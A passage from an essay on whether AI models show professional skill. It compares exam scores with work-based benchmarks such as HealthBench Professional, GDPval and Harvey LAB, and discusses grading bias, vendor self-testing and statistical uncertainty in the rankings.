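Professional exams are an imperfect measure of human skill too. Raji says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how real doctors perform, and Martínez doubts that the bar exam measures competence in human lawyers. Yet society lets people practise partly because they passed, so critics who give a model no credit for passing seem inconsistent. But passing is only one of several conditions for a licence, and a model that has only taken the exam hasn't met the others. No country licenses a doctor on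 multiple-choice answers alone. The degree, the supervised year and the practical exam make up for much of what the questions miss, and a licensing body can later withdraw the licence.

Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the licensing exam as unrealistic if OpenEvidence's tool had done badly in it, or treated the result as a weakness to fix. Most would surely have counted a bad result against the tool, so a good one must count slightly in its favour.

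An exam with weak validity can't show that models have professional skill, but its weakness isn't evidence that they lack it. The fair way to find out is to give models and professionals the same work and have people who know the job judge the results.

### Tests based on professional work

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces exam questions with 5,000 health conversations. Responses are marked against criteria that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to write (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). GPT-4.1 does the marking, and it agreed with physicians' marks about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 were scoring higher than answers written by physicians. But averages can hide rare, serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in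 the Medical Domain* reports that performance fell by a third when models were judged on their worst response to a question.

A harder version followed in April 2026. It uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each task, according to *HealthBench Professional*. The Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the first results.

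| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Three of the four models in their ordinary form scored at least as high as the physicians. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in the clinical version of ChatGPT than on its own, an improvement that testing the model alone would not show.

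OpenAI built this benchmark and tested its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. The selection of examples probably didn't help those models, since OpenAI deliberately included many that were difficult for them. The marking criteria may be a bigger problem. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's critique of a 2026 study of emergency diagnosis, argues that criteria which reward naming many possibilities favour AI, especially when little is known about the patient. In that study, the AI's advantage over doctors was largest at triage and shrank as more information became available. Any scheme that awards points for each item mentioned could have a similar bias, because busy physicians write shorter answers than models do.

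*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers more professions, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the full set. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and included the files a colleague would need. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's document with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer.

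Models have improved quickly on this test:

- **October 2025:** experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.
- **December 2025:** OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9%, according to Fortune (2025).
- **2026:** the research poster for *GDPval* gives roughly 74% for the top model.

The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, so a score of 74% has a standard error of about three points. The difference between the last two figures may be due to chance, but both are far above the first.

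These results are much better evidence of professional skill than a C-Eval score, and they cover two of the same fields, law and accounting. The healthcare occupations in GDPval are nurses, nurse practitioners, managers and administrative staff, so HIT Consultant's report that GPT-5.2 beat the human baseline in "every medical role measured" doesn't apply to physicians. The test is also limited to work on a computer, and each task comes with a complete brief, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client's problem is before writing anything. According to a review of AI in law cited in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (Reiter, 2025), the abilities that would have the most impact in legal work are the hardest to measure.

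The models' failures on GDPval also differ from exam mistakes. The most common was not following instructions, for example by leaving out a document the brief had asked for, which could lose a client even if the model knew every rule in the accountants' exam.

A preference test can also reward work that contains a serious error. An expert may prefer a well-written contract with one invented clause that could make it worthless. *Harvey LAB*, a set of 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, addresses this in its scoring. In the version that Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page describes, three judges mark each document against a list of criteria, and a document with a material invention gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

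### Do the exam leaders lead at work?

Among the strongest models, those that do better on academic questions don't reliably do better on professional tasks. Vellum, a software company, compares several models using a table that OpenAI published in September 2026. Three of the models have scores on both Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very difficult academic questions, and *HealthBench Professional*.

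| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 63.4 |

The three models rank in reverse order on the two tests. With only three models, this could be chance, and OpenAI's role in the medical benchmark might favour its own model. But that role can't explain why Anthropic's Fable 5.1 does better than Fable 5 on academic questions and worse on clinical ones.

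A different ranking again comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that runs GDPval's tasks on many models. It gives the models a web browser and a computer to work with, then compares their documents in pairs. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap *d* between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

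In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than all three, ranked sixth with 1830. The formula predicts that Opus 5.5 would win about 55% of its comparisons with Fable 5.2. Even that small lead is uncertain, because each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. OpenAI created the tasks, but none of its models ranked in the top 15.

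This ranking compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show how far ahead of human professionals any of them is. It also doesn't show whether the C-Eval leaders do well at work, since most of them are base models, which can't carry out work tasks.
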